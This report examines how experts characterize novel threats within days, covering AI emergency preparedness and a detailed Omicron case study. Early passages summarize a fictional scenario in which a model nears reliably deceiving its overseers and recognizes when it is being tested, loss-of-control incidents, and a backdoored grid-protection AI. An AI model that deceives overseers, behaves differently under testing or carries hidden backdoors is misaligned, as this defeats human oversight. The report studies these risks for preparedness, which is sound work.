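# Rapid expert characterization of novel threats and what it implies for AI capability jumps

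## What it means to characterize a threat within days

Rapid expert characterization means trying to establish, within days of noticing a new threat, what it is, how much harm it can do and what would reduce that harm. Epidemiologists do this when a virus acquires new mutations, security engineers when someone finds a flaw in widely used software, and nuclear regulators when a reactor loses its cooling. More recently, governments have begun trying to do it for artificial intelligence (AI).

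A company might finish training an AI model and run first tests that suggest it can do far more than anyone expected, such as break into computer networks without human help. A government that heard of this might want experts to determine within a week whether the tests are right, what someone could do with the model, and whether anyone should restrict it, but hardly anybody outside the company would have used it.

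Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already doubt that anyone can safely release their companies' strongest internal models, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026), an Axios newsletter item based on more than two dozen sources. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), also from November 2026, describes growing fear of recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor by itself.

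### Why AI policy writers want answers in days

A small literature on "AI emergency preparedness" covers what a government would need in such a week. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as the ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats from AI, and draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. In one of its three scenarios, a company's AI research suddenly speeds up. Older models had made the research two to three times faster, and preliminary estimates put the new model at ten times. The company's tests show that the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably and that it recognizes when it is being tested. The evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom to call in government.

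The scenario is fictional, and Wasil and colleagues claim only that it is plausible. It shows how awkward the first days could be, since officials would receive test results that even the testers distrust. The proposed remedies include a hotline whose staff would recognize an AI emergency, auditors who work inside the companies, a dedicated government unit, regular drills, and "triggers", which are conditions set in advance for putting an emergency plan into effect.

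Staffing is a separate obstacle. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) lists rapid assessment of AI capabilities to predict further attacks among the jobs specialists would do in a crisis. Most of those specialists work outside government, and even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. The highest security clearances can take more than a year. LawAI therefore proposes a reserve corps of technical experts vetted and cleared in advance, and retainer contracts with others.

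*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It finds no common framework for recognizing such an incident and no clear threshold for when one should trigger an emergency response. Without such a threshold, someone has to judge from early and partial evidence whether an incident is an emergency.

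In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) are skeptical of planning around predicted threats, because experts' forecasts for AI differ by orders of magnitude and new abilities can emerge abruptly. They propose that governments identify and build the powers and skills that help across many scenarios. In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 such response capabilities and judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not use the capability in time without preparing it first. The evidence is thin because the team assigned the ratings itself and rated each capability at most twice, and it treats the results as tentative. The approach also makes early diagnosis more important, because a government that has not planned for a particular threat still has to work out which capabilities to use when one arrives.

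*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a dilemma for policymakers. Countermeasures take time to develop, so waiting for full evidence may let the harm arrive first, but acting on projections may lead to blunt and unnecessary regulation. A sound assessment in the first week would ease this dilemma, which is the main reason to ask whether one is possible.

Governments have taken up parts of this agenda. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for adding AI incidents to existing response doctrine, in a passage that Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote in *AI Incident Management*. More than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the federal government's new term for AI.) The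 division of responsibilities among those who develop, deploy and use models still needed to be clarified. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

### The six questions

Characterizing a threat means answering six questions about it. The table gives the answers for a hypothetical case in which a company has trained a powerful model but not yet released it.

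| Question | What it asks | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | What is it? | A new language model from a known developer, with extra training in programming |
| Mechanism | How does it work? | It finds a software flaw, writes code to exploit it, and keeps its plan straight over hundreds of steps where older models got lost |
| Severity | How bad is it where it strikes? | One unskilled operator could take over a mid-sized firm's network in a day |
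| Reach | How far does it extend? | Forty partner firms have access, and only the developer holds a copy of the model |
| Trajectory | Where is it heading? | The developer expects a stronger version in three months and a rival's equivalent in nine |
| Remedy | What reduces the harm? | Restrict access while software makers repair the flaws that the model has found |

Questions about a threat's mechanism, severity and reach need separate answers because the evidence for them comes from different people at different times. Someone who reads the code of a flawed program may understand the mechanism in an afternoon and have no idea how many machines run it. Total harm is roughly severity multiplied by reach, so errors in the two estimates also multiply. If experts could be off by a factor of three on severity and a factor of ten on reach, their estimate of total harm could be off by a factor of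 thirty.

The first step, identifying the threat, is sometimes the hardest. In one of LawAI's scenarios, operators of the American power grid notice small, unexplained fluctuations while the AI system that guards the grid reports nothing wrong. They suspect a backdoor (hidden behavior that an attacker can switch on) but find no evidence of a breach. They cannot simply turn the system off, because essential services depend on it, so the remedy has to wait until someone can identify the cause.

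### Where the clock starts

"Within days" means little without a stated starting point. There are at least five possibilities: when the threat emerges, when someone first detects it, when it is privately reported to an authority, when it is publicly disclosed, and when assessors get access to it. These events don't always happen in the same order.

| Starting point | Date | Days until the assessment |
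|---|---|---|
| Emergence: training ends | March 1 | 45 |
| First detection: staff notice the model's hacking ability | March 20 | 26 |
| Private report: the company tells the government | April 2 | 13 |
| Access: government experts start testing | April 9 | 6 |
| Public disclosure: the company announces the model | April 12 | 3 |

We could accurately say that experts took three days, counting from when they got access, or that the government had no assessment for six and a half weeks, counting from when the threat emerged. The time from access measures how quickly the assessors work, while the time from emergence measures how long everyone else was exposed without knowing it. More skilled assessors can't shorten the part of that exposure that passes before anyone calls them.

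How long a characterization takes also depends on whether the count ends when the assessment is completed or when it is published. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), on June 16, 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's AI testing unit completed its assessment on July 8, 22 days after the model's release, and published its findings on July 17, 31 days after the release.

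Zhang and colleagues compare laws that now limit one part of the timeline, the time a developer has to report an incident to an authority. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Because these rules concern incidents, a model that turns out to be much stronger than expected but has harmed no one may not trigger any of these deadlines.

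A first-week estimate is a judgement that experts make within about seven days of recognizing a threat or of its disclosure. It may be a number or a sentence.

### Reference classes

In the first week, experts have little direct evidence about a new threat, so they compare it with past cases. They choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases they consider similar enough to guide their expectations, and count how often the outcome in question occurred. They start with that frequency and adjust it for what they know about the new threat.

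Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI developers have announced twelve dramatic advances and independent tests have confirmed three. Before looking at the thirteenth announcement, an assessor would put the chance that it is genuine at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. An early test then gives a result that is four times as common among genuine advances as among exaggerated ones. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%.

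The estimate depends heavily on which past announcements the assessor counts. Another assessor might count only the five in which the developer held the model back from release, three of which proved genuine. The odds then start at 3 to 2, and the same test result raises them to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The two assessors reach different estimates even though they agree on every fact about the new model. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and no general rule resolves it.

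A badly chosen class has left governments poorly prepared. Mengesha and colleagues recount that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's register of risks from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for one did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Influenza was a fair guide to the kind of event that was coming, but it poorly predicted how the disease would spread.

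AI testing also uses looser comparisons. The US assessment found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, and its hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A reader who knew what people had done with the older models could immediately form an expectation about the new one.

### Comparing early answers with later findings

For every case, this report compares what experts said in the first days with what investigators established later. The comparison goes question by question because a team can be right about how a threat works but badly wrong about how far it reaches. An early "we do not know" counts as an open answer, not an error.

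Measurable properties of a threat, such as how fast a virus spreads or which versions of a program contain a flaw, are a better standard for scoring early assessments than the final toll. Officials often plan around a reasonable worst case, a deliberately pessimistic but plausible scenario, and a milder outcome does not refute it because it was not meant as a best estimate. Damage can also fall short of a forecast because people responded to it by repairing their servers or staying at home.

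### Capability jumps and the bodies that test for them

A capability jump is an increase in what AI systems can do that is markedly larger or earlier than the previous trend implied. The same departure from the trend can be measured in size or in time. On the scale that the US testing unit used for GLM-5.2, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved a task half the time would now solve it about ten times in eleven. If the best models had been gaining 100 points a quarter and the next one gained 400 in one quarter, it would be 300 points above the trend, or nine months ahead of it. An assessor therefore needs both a test result and a trend line to identify a jump, and experts can disagree about either.

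The test results come from evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Two government bodies recur in the AI cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order in September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and the US center's page is now headed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center's assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared under the older name.

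The American unit receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. At that time, the unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### The cases

Four of the cases come from outside AI. Scientists identified Omicron, a variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, in November 2021. Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, and Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, were flaws in software that a large part of the internet relied on. The fourth case is the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan in March 2011. The AI cases are Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3.

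In each of the seven cases, experts made early, on-the-record judgments that can be checked against later work, though seven cases are far too few to yield a success rate. The obstacles the experts faced also differed. A virus keeps changing while people study it. Anyone can read a faulty line of code, but nobody has a list of the machines that run it. At Fukushima, the engineers knew the design of the reactors but could not get near them. Outside testers needed Anthropic's permission to use Mythos Preview, whereas anyone with enough hardware could run the two Chinese models once their developers had published the weights.

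## Omicron: from a failed test signal to a named variant

In October 2021, South Africa was emerging from its third wave of COVID-19, driven by the Delta variant. Viana, Moyo and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*, report only 100 to 200 new cases a day between October 10 and November 15, with fewer than 2% of tests positive. The paper's authors include several of the scientists who discovered Omicron. A routine test that had partly failed gave the first sign that the lull was ending.

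### S-gene target failure

A PCR test for COVID-19 copies short stretches of the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. Any one stretch can mutate, so these tests typically look for at least two. The widely used TaqPath test looks for three, one of them in the S gene, which encodes the spike protein that the virus uses to enter human cells. If a mutation deletes the piece of the S gene that the test looks for, that signal disappears but the other two remain, a pattern virologists call S-gene target failure. The patient still gets a correct positive result, and the laboratory gets a hint that the virus may be unusual before anyone has sequenced it (read its whole genome).

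Omicron's spike protein lacks the amino acids at positions 69 and 70, which makes the test's S-gene signal fail. The Alpha variant, which spread in late 2020, has the same deletion, so a missing signal did not by itself mean a new variant. In South Africa, however, it was hard to explain without one. Scientists at the National Institute for Communicable Diseases (NICD) had seen no Alpha there since August, according to NDTV's *It Was Scary* (2021), a Reuters story based on interviews with the discoverers. Where Alpha was still common, the same test result would have drawn little attention.

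On November 4, Alicia Vermeulen, a junior scientist at the private testing company Lancet Laboratories, saw the anomaly in a single positive test and told her manager, according to local press reports that Sguazzin recounts in *How a missing gene led South African scientists to find omicron*. The anomaly appeared several more times over the next week. Medical Xpress (2021) reports 22 such positive tests in early November, mostly from around Pretoria, at a company facility that processed 18,000 tests a day. There was also a hint in Pretoria's wastewater, where the amount of virus rose sharply around the end of October, according to Lister and McKenzie in *How South African scientists discovered Omicron and set off a global chain reaction*.

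### From eight samples to a designation

The first genomes came from Botswana. During routine weekly surveillance on November 17 and 18, scientists there sequenced four samples taken on November 11 from visitors on a diplomatic mission. They found an unusual set of mutations and reported it to the health ministry on November 22.

On Friday, November 19, Raquel Viana, Lancet's head of science, sequenced eight samples with S-gene target failure. All eight had so many mutations that she wondered whether something had gone wrong. She phoned Daniel Amoako, a gene sequencer at NICD, whose team retested the samples over the weekend and found the same mutations. They also suspected a mistake at first. The suspicion was reasonable, since several early genomes did contain sequencing errors, which Viana and colleagues later removed by reassembling the raw data with different software.

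The eight samples could not show how common the new virus was, because Lancet had picked them for their missing signal. The scientists therefore sequenced 32 routine samples from several places in Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg and Pretoria, and found the same virus in 29 (91%). If the 32 were a random draw, the true share would probably be between 75% and 98%, but they were not entirely random because the network had added samples from the area where cases were rising. NICD's *Frequently asked questions* (2021) about the new lineage gave a share above 70% in a larger set of 71 genomes, so by either count the virus already dominated in Gauteng.

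On Tuesday, November 23, the NICD team entered its genomes into GISAID, an international database of virus sequences, and found matches from Botswana and Hong Kong. The Hong Kong patient had returned from South Africa on November 11 and tested positive in quarantine two days later. Laboratories in three places had found the same genome, which made a local error very unlikely and showed that the virus had already crossed borders.

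Accounts differ on when the South African government learned of the variant. According to the Reuters story, NICD told the health department on November 23, but the department's acting head, Nicholas Crisp, told Sguazzin he first learned of it on the evening of November 24. That day the variant received its technical name, B.1.1.529, and South Africa notified the World Health Organization (WHO). The health minister announced the discovery on November 25. On November 26 WHO convened its advisory group on virus evolution and, on the group's advice, designated B.1.1.529 a "variant of concern" with the name Omicron.

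### What the genome allowed experts to predict

By late 2021, virologists had spent nearly two years studying what individual mutations do to this virus, so they could compare a new genome with a catalogue of known effects. Tom Peacock, a virologist at Imperial College London, did so on November 23 with a handful of sequences. In a note quoted by The London Economic, he wrote of "predicted escape from most known monoclonal antibodies", which are laboratory-made antibodies used as drugs. He also pointed out that the variant was still at very low numbers.

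Peacock explained the reasoning in *Experts discuss new variant B.1.1.529* (Duncan and Head, 2021). After infection or vaccination, people make a mixture of antibodies that attach to different parts of the spike. A virus that changes one part escapes some of them, but the others usually still work. Omicron had mutations in every part of the spike where antibodies were known to attach, so Peacock expected those other antibodies to work less well too.

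Viana and colleagues later reviewed the evidence on Omicron's individual mutations. The variant has more than 30 mutations in its spike, including 15 in the region that binds to human cells. Earlier experiments had shown that five of those 15, each tested alone, strengthen binding. The team expected seven to interfere substantially with at least three of the four main classes of antibodies that block the virus. Three more mutations lie next to the furin cleavage site, where an enzyme cuts the spike before the virus fuses with a cell. Changes there had accompanied faster spread in earlier variants.

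These predictions assumed that each mutation would behave in Omicron as it had elsewhere. *Here's what Omicron can tell us about how COVID-19 variants are discovered* (de Oliveira, Venter and colleagues, 2021) cautioned just after the designation that nobody had seen this combination before and that many of the mutations were new. Peacock noted that a large set of changes can also handicap a virus so badly that it never spreads beyond one patient, but the rising case numbers in Gauteng were already evidence against that. The sequence was even less informative about cellular immunity, the part of the immune response that destroys infected cells and does not depend on antibodies.

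The UK Health Security Agency's *SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern and variants under investigation in England* (2021), published on November 26, disclosed that its forecast was based on the mutations' location, computer models of the spike's structure and experience with other variants, and that "there is no confirmatory laboratory data."

Within weeks, laboratory tests in *Omicron-B.1.1.529 leads to widespread escape from neutralizing antibody responses* confirmed the predicted loss of antibody protection. The mutations near the furin site had suggested that the virus would fuse with cells more readily, but *Attenuated fusogenicity and pathogenicity of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* (2022) found that it fused less readily. One likely reason for the difference is that an antibody attaches to a small patch of the spike that scientists can study mutation by mutation, whereas fusion depends on how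 the whole protein moves.

### Measurement and inference in the WHO statement

WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021), a statement of about 600 words, separates measured findings from tentative ones fairly clearly in its wording. WHO stated as fact that infections in South Africa had risen steeply in recent weeks, that the first confirmed sample dated from November 9, that one widely used PCR test failed to detect one of its three targets, and that PCR tests in general still detected the virus. It wrote more cautiously that preliminary evidence "suggests" a higher risk of reinfection, that cases "appear" to be increasing in almost all provinces, and that the variant "may have a growth advantage".

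The last inference relied on S-gene target failure, which had first served as a warning. Once sequencing had tied the missing signal to the new lineage, scientists could also use it to track the lineage's share of positive tests without waiting for each sample's genome. By November 24, the signal was missing in more than two-thirds of positive tests in Gauteng. The method worked less well where few laboratories used the TaqPath test. In Eastern Cape province, for example, the figures for the last two full weeks of November are based on two and four data points, respectively.

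Even a good measurement of the variant's share could not show why it was rising. Cases had been so low that a few outbreaks could shift that share, the first clusters were in universities and colleges, and South Africans had relaxed many of their precautions. De Oliveira and colleagues wrote that they could not yet tell whether the variant spread between people more efficiently than Delta.

Shortly before the designation, NICD had said that the virus did not yet meet WHO's criteria for a variant of concern, or even for the lesser category, a variant of interest. WHO's definition requires a comparative assessment that has "demonstrated" at least one harmful change, such as faster spread, more severe disease or reduced vaccine effectiveness. In its designation statement, WHO relied on evidence "indicative of a detrimental change in COVID-19 epidemiology", a lower standard. Two days later, in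 *Update on Omicron* (2021), WHO instead cited several mutations that might affect how the virus behaved.

The designation makes most sense as a decision to act before there was proof. WHO mainly asked countries to gather information by sequencing more samples, sharing genomes, reporting their first cases and running field and laboratory studies. A false alarm would have wasted some of that effort, but waiting would have delayed the response to a fast-spreading virus. Some governments also imposed travel bans, which did far more harm to South Africa than WHO's requests did.

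On November 28, 2021, WHO's *Enhancing Readiness for Omicron (B.1.1.529)* rated the overall global risk "very high" while listing transmissibility, vaccine protection and severity as the main uncertainties. WHO could rate the risk as high without knowing the severity because enough simultaneous infections can overwhelm hospitals even if each infection is no worse than before.

### Three days or seven weeks

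Viana and colleagues note that WHO designated Omicron within three days of the first genome upload. Counting from other events gives very different results.

| Starting point | Date in 2021 | Days until WHO's designation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated common ancestor of the sampled viruses | October 9 | 48 |
| First odd test result at Lancet | November 4 | 22 |
| Earliest confirmed South African sample | November 8 | 18 |
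| Lancet sequences eight samples | November 19 | 7 |
| Scientists upload the first genomes | November 23 | 3 |
| South Africa notifies WHO | November 24 | 2 |

The October date is an estimate. As a virus spreads, its descendants collect copying errors at a fairly steady rate, so the differences among sampled genomes indicate how long ago they shared an ancestor. Viana and colleagues applied this method to 553 genomes from southern Africa and estimated October 9, with a 95% range from September 30 to October 20. That range puts the delay between 37 and 57 days. By the start of December, the American virologists Trevor Bedford and Kristian Andersen had publicly estimated early and mid-October from far fewer genomes, so this part of the first assessment held up well.

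The lineage may be older than the last common ancestor of the sampled viruses, which is all the method can date. Omicron had no close known relatives from which it could recently have descended, so its ancestors must have gathered most of their mutations somewhere that nobody was sequencing.

Of the 48 days, 26 passed before anyone noticed an odd test, 15 between that test and the first South African genomes, and seven between those genomes and the designation. The experts could hardly have shortened the first period, when very few people carried the virus. The second had the most room for improvement, since some of the sequencing machines in use could process a batch within 24 hours. Requiring laboratories to immediately sequence any cluster of failed S-gene signals might have saved a week or more, but they would have chased some false alarms, because a single missing signal can simply mean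 that a sample contained little virus.

WHO had taken much longer to designate earlier variants. According to its *Tracking SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2021), the earliest samples of Alpha date from September 2020 and those of Beta from May 2020. WHO designated both on December 18, 2020, about three and seven months later, respectively. It designated Omicron 18 days after the earliest confirmed sample. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because scientists had had a year to search stored samples for early Alpha and Beta but had barely begun to look for early Omicron.

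### The six questions on November 26

By the day of Omicron's designation, scientists in several laboratories had read its full genome and established that it was a new lineage, not a descendant of Delta or Beta. They had also found a cheap way to recognize it.

On mechanism, experts had good grounds to expect that the virus would evade many antibodies, but they could not say how much of its growth came from that and how much from greater transmissibility. On trajectory, they expected the variant to spread but could not say how fast. SAnews' *New COVID-19 variant detected in SA* (2021) reported that the health minister, Joe Phaahla, warned on November 25 that it would be "all over" within weeks. By December 16, scientists had detected it in 87 countries.

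Officials had only a lower bound on how far Omicron had spread. The UK Health Security Agency reported no detected British cases on November 26, and the first came to light the next day, according to SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021), from a group of modelers who advised the British government. Nine people in Scotland who later tested positive had all attended the same event on November 20, so the variant was already in Britain when the agency accurately reported that laboratories had not detected it. Dutch scientists also found Omicron in a sample from November 19. By December 1, ECDC's *Threat Assessment Brief* (2021), from the European Union's disease control agency, counted 352 confirmed cases in 27 countries.

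Advice on countermeasures came mostly from experience with earlier variants. Masks, ventilation and distancing do not depend on the shape of the spike protein, and the PCR tests still worked. It was less certain how well vaccines would work. NICD thought it likely that they would still protect well against hospitalization and death, and WHO's technical brief of November 28 called it reasonable to assume "some protection". In its public update that day, WHO wrote that "current vaccines remain effective against severe disease and death", although nobody had yet measured this for Omicron.

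No one yet knew how severe Omicron was. The first known patients were mostly young, and young people rarely become seriously ill with any variant. On December 3, a week after the designation, the UK Health Security Agency's *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021) gave color-coded ratings for transmissibility, immunity and treatments, all with low confidence, but its entry for severity was "Insufficient data".

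## Omicron: estimating spread, immune escape and severity

When WHO named Omicron on November 26, 2021, nobody had reliably measured how fast it spread, how much of people's existing immunity it evaded or how ill it made them. Figures for its spread came first, measurements of immune escape followed in early December, and severity took longest to estimate. Imperial College London published two severity estimates six days apart in December, and only the second found Omicron milder than Delta.

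### How fast Omicron spread

An epidemic grows exponentially when cases multiply by the same factor each day. At a growth rate of *r* per day, cases reach e^(*rt*) times their starting level after *t* days and double every 0.693/*r* days.

Omicron's growth was obvious from routine testing. In Gauteng, the share of tests that were positive rose from under 1% in the week beginning October 31 to 16% three weeks later and 35% the week after that. Viana and colleagues estimated the growth rate from the same virus genomes they had used to date Omicron's common ancestor. The shape of a virus's family tree depends on how fast the outbreak grew, because when an outbreak grows rapidly, most of the surviving branches split off early. Their main estimate was a growth rate of 0.137 per day, or a doubling time of 5.1 days, but two other analyses gave much faster growth.

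| Genomes and model | Doubling time (95% range) | Growth over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All of southern Africa, constant growth | 5.1 days (4.0–7.0) | 59-fold |
| Gauteng only, constant growth | 2.8 days (2.1–4.2) | about 1,700-fold |
| South Africa and Botswana, allowing for changes in sampling | 3.9 days (3.5–4.3) | about 200-fold |

The first analysis treats southern Africa as a single population with one growth rate, although the variant reached some provinces weeks after others. This may be why its growth estimate is the slowest. The third accounts for changes over time in how many infections laboratories sequenced, such as extra sampling where cases were rising. The main estimate of 5.1 days lies outside the third model's 95% range. Such ranges describe only the uncertainty within one model, and here the choice of model affected the estimate more than that uncertainty did.

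Case counts gave some of the shorter estimates of Omicron's doubling time. *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron* estimated doubling times of 2.0 to 3.3 days from weekly cases in Gauteng and KwaZulu-Natal. *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron (B.1.1.529) in England* cites even earlier South African estimates of one to two days.

England soon had better data. Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Growth, population distribution and immune escape of Omicron in England*, found that Omicron's share of cases doubled every 2.0 days up to December 11. Imperial College London published this analysis on December 16 as Report 49. The same data gave a doubling time of 1.6 days for the odds that a case was Omicron. A variant that goes from 10% to 20% of cases doubles its share but multiplies its odds by 2.25, and this difference grows as the variant becomes more common.

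Epidemiologists also wanted to know the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Calculating it from a growth rate requires the typical time between one infection and the next. Ferguson and colleagues assumed 5.2 days and a reproduction number of 1 for Delta. Growth of 0.43 per day then gives 1 + 0.43 × 5.2, or about 3.2. With an interval of three days, the answer would be 2.3. Nobody had measured that interval well for Omicron, so the growth rate was much more certain than the reproduction number.

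### Easier transmission or immune escape?

Viana and colleagues estimated that Omicron cases in Gauteng grew 5.4-fold per week relative to Delta cases (95% range 3.1 to 10.1). They warned that targeted sequencing and a few large outbreaks could have inflated this figure. The estimate also did not show whether Omicron was outgrowing Delta because it passed more easily between people or because it could infect people whom Delta could not.

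Whether immune escape alone could explain Omicron's faster spread depends on how many people were already immune to Delta. Suppose, for illustration, that each Omicron case caused 2.4 times as many new infections as each Delta case. If 40% of the population is immune to Delta, Delta can infect the other 60%. A variant that evaded all of that immunity could infect everyone, but that is only 1.7 times as many people, so it must also transmit more easily. If 60% are immune, total escape makes 2.5 times as many people susceptible, which could be just enough to account for the difference. If 80% are immune, the variant needs to evade immunity in only about a third of them.

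Viana and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. They thought immunity in South Africa was probably above 60%, partly because a survey in Gauteng had found antibodies in more than 70% of people. They therefore concluded that immune escape was a major driver of Omicron's growth, but they could not rule out that the virus had also become more transmissible, or even less transmissible.

Reinfections provided separate evidence. A virus that only transmits more easily raises everyone's risk of infection, whereas one that evades immunity raises it most for people who have already been infected. *Increased risk of SARS-CoV-2 reinfection associated with emergence of Omicron* (Pulliam, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2022) looked for that difference in South Africa's national test records, counting a positive test as a suspected reinfection if it came at least 90 days after the same person's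 last positive test.

Their first method predicted how many reinfections there would be if the virus had not changed. They assumed that a previously infected person's daily risk of reinfection was proportional to the number of cases around them, estimated that ratio from data up to February 2021, and projected it forward. Reinfections stayed within the predicted range throughout the Delta wave and began to exceed it in November 2021.

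The team also estimated the ratio of reinfection risk to first-infection risk, which was 0.15 in the first wave, 0.12 in the second and 0.09 in the third, the Delta wave. From November 1 until the start of the fourth wave it was 0.25, nearly three times as high as under Delta. The exact ratios depend on how many infections the team assumed testing had missed, but the November jump also appeared under other assumptions.

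Pulliam and colleagues had developed the method to monitor earlier variants, and they saw the signal before any laboratory had tested antibodies against Omicron. They dated each case by when the laboratory received the sample. Counting cases by report date would have shown a surge that had not happened. On November 23, the day scientists uploaded the first South African genomes, officials reported 18,585 cases, but 93% of these came from samples that laboratories had received before November.

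The analysis showed that immune escape contributed to the spread, but not how much. Few of the reinfections were sequenced to confirm the variant, the records did not show who had been vaccinated, and the team advised caution about using its results to estimate the size of the effect. Report 49, by Ferguson and colleagues, later gave a firmer estimate from English data, putting the risk of reinfection with Omicron at 5.4 times the risk with Delta. An earlier study of British health workers had found that a past infection prevented 85% of reinfections over six months, leaving 15% of the original risk. Multiplying 15% by 5.4 gives 81%, so a past infection gave only about 19% protection against Omicron.

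### Neutralization tests

A neutralization assay measures how well antibodies in a person's blood stop a virus from infecting cells. Technicians take plasma, the liquid part of the blood, and dilute it in steps. They mix each dilution with live virus, wait an hour, and add the mixture to a layer of human cells. About 18 hours later they stain the cells and count the clusters of infection. The result is the dilution at which the plasma prevents half of the clusters. If that dilution is 2,000-fold for the original virus but only 100-fold for a variant, neutralization has dropped 20-fold.

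Alex Sigal's laboratory at the Africa Health Research Institute in Durban announced the first result for Omicron on December 7, eleven days after the variant's designation. The team tested plasma from 12 people with two doses of the Pfizer vaccine and found a 41-fold drop in neutralization, according to Mishra and Erman's *Study Pfizer vaccine only partially protects vs Omicron*. Sigal said more experiments would probably change the figure. Plasma from five of the six people who had also had COVID-19 still neutralized the variant.

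Ten days later the estimate had fallen by almost half. *SARS-CoV-2 Omicron has extensive but incomplete escape of Pfizer BNT162b2 elicited neutralization* (Cele, Jackson and colleagues, 2021), a preprint from Sigal's laboratory, reported a 22-fold drop in 19 people, with a 95% range from 16 to 30. The average dilution fell from 1,963 for the original virus to 89 for Omicron. *Omicron extensively but incompletely escapes Pfizer BNT162b2 neutralization* (Cele, Jackson and colleagues, 2021), the version published in *Nature* on December 23, gave the same figure. In six samples, even the most concentrated plasma did not block half of the Omicron infections, so the team had to extrapolate. Without those six the drop was 19-fold. A few such samples can shift the average a lot in a group of 12.

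Other laboratories' results agreed with the revised figure. *Neutralization of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron by BNT162b2 mRNA vaccine–elicited human sera* (Muik, Lui and colleagues, 2022) reported a drop in neutralization of more than 22-fold after two doses, in a study of 51 people. The team worked for the vaccine's makers and used a different method, testing a harmless virus that carried Omicron's spike instead of Omicron itself.

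Vaccine protection does not fall in proportion to antibody activity, so Sigal's team estimated the effect of the 22-fold drop with a model that researchers had fitted to earlier vaccine trials. In that model, a person with 20% of a typical recovered patient's antibody activity has a 50% chance of protection from symptomatic illness. The same chance of protection from severe disease requires only 3%. Shortly after two doses, the Pfizer vaccine produced about 2.4 times the activity of a recovered patient. Dividing that by 22 leaves about 11%, which is below the threshold for symptomatic illness but well above the one for severe disease.

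For people with two doses and no earlier infection, the model predicted 35% protection against symptomatic illness and 77% (range 42% to 93%) against severe disease. The team left the severe-disease estimate out of the *Nature* paper. Using the original 41-fold drop, before it was corrected, the same formula gives roughly 23% protection against symptomatic illness. Both the original and corrected figures supported giving people another dose.

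The experiments also showed that Omicron still entered cells through the same receptor as earlier variants. Sigal had feared that it had changed so much that it might use a different one, which would have made many existing drugs useless. AHRI's *Omicron incompletely escapes immunity induced by the Pfizer vaccine* quotes him calling the variant "a tractable problem with the tools that we have already got."

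But laboratory results had misled people about earlier variants. Sigal's team measured a four- to fivefold drop for Beta, yet Pulliam and colleagues found no increase in reinfections when Beta spread through South Africa. Immune cells and antibodies that the assay does not measure may have compensated for the drop. For Omicron, the laboratory drop was several times as large, and the reinfection records also suggested immune escape.

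### The first measurements of vaccine protection

On December 10, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its first estimates of how well vaccines protected people against Omicron (Smout, 2021, *Boosters significantly restore protection vs Omicron, UK says*, Reuters). The agency's epidemiologists compared people with symptoms who tested positive with those who tested negative. Both groups had felt ill and sought a test, which removes some of the differences between people who get vaccinated and people who don't. If the odds of being vaccinated are a quarter as high among those who tested positive as among those who tested negative, the vaccine is 75% effective.

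The team estimated from only 581 Omicron cases that two Pfizer doses gave 34% to 37% protection against symptomatic illness after 15 weeks or more, and that a booster raised this to about 76% (range 56% to 86%). The two-dose estimate was close to the laboratory prediction of 35%, but this was partly luck, since Sigal's team had used blood taken soon after vaccination and the British patients were months past their second dose.

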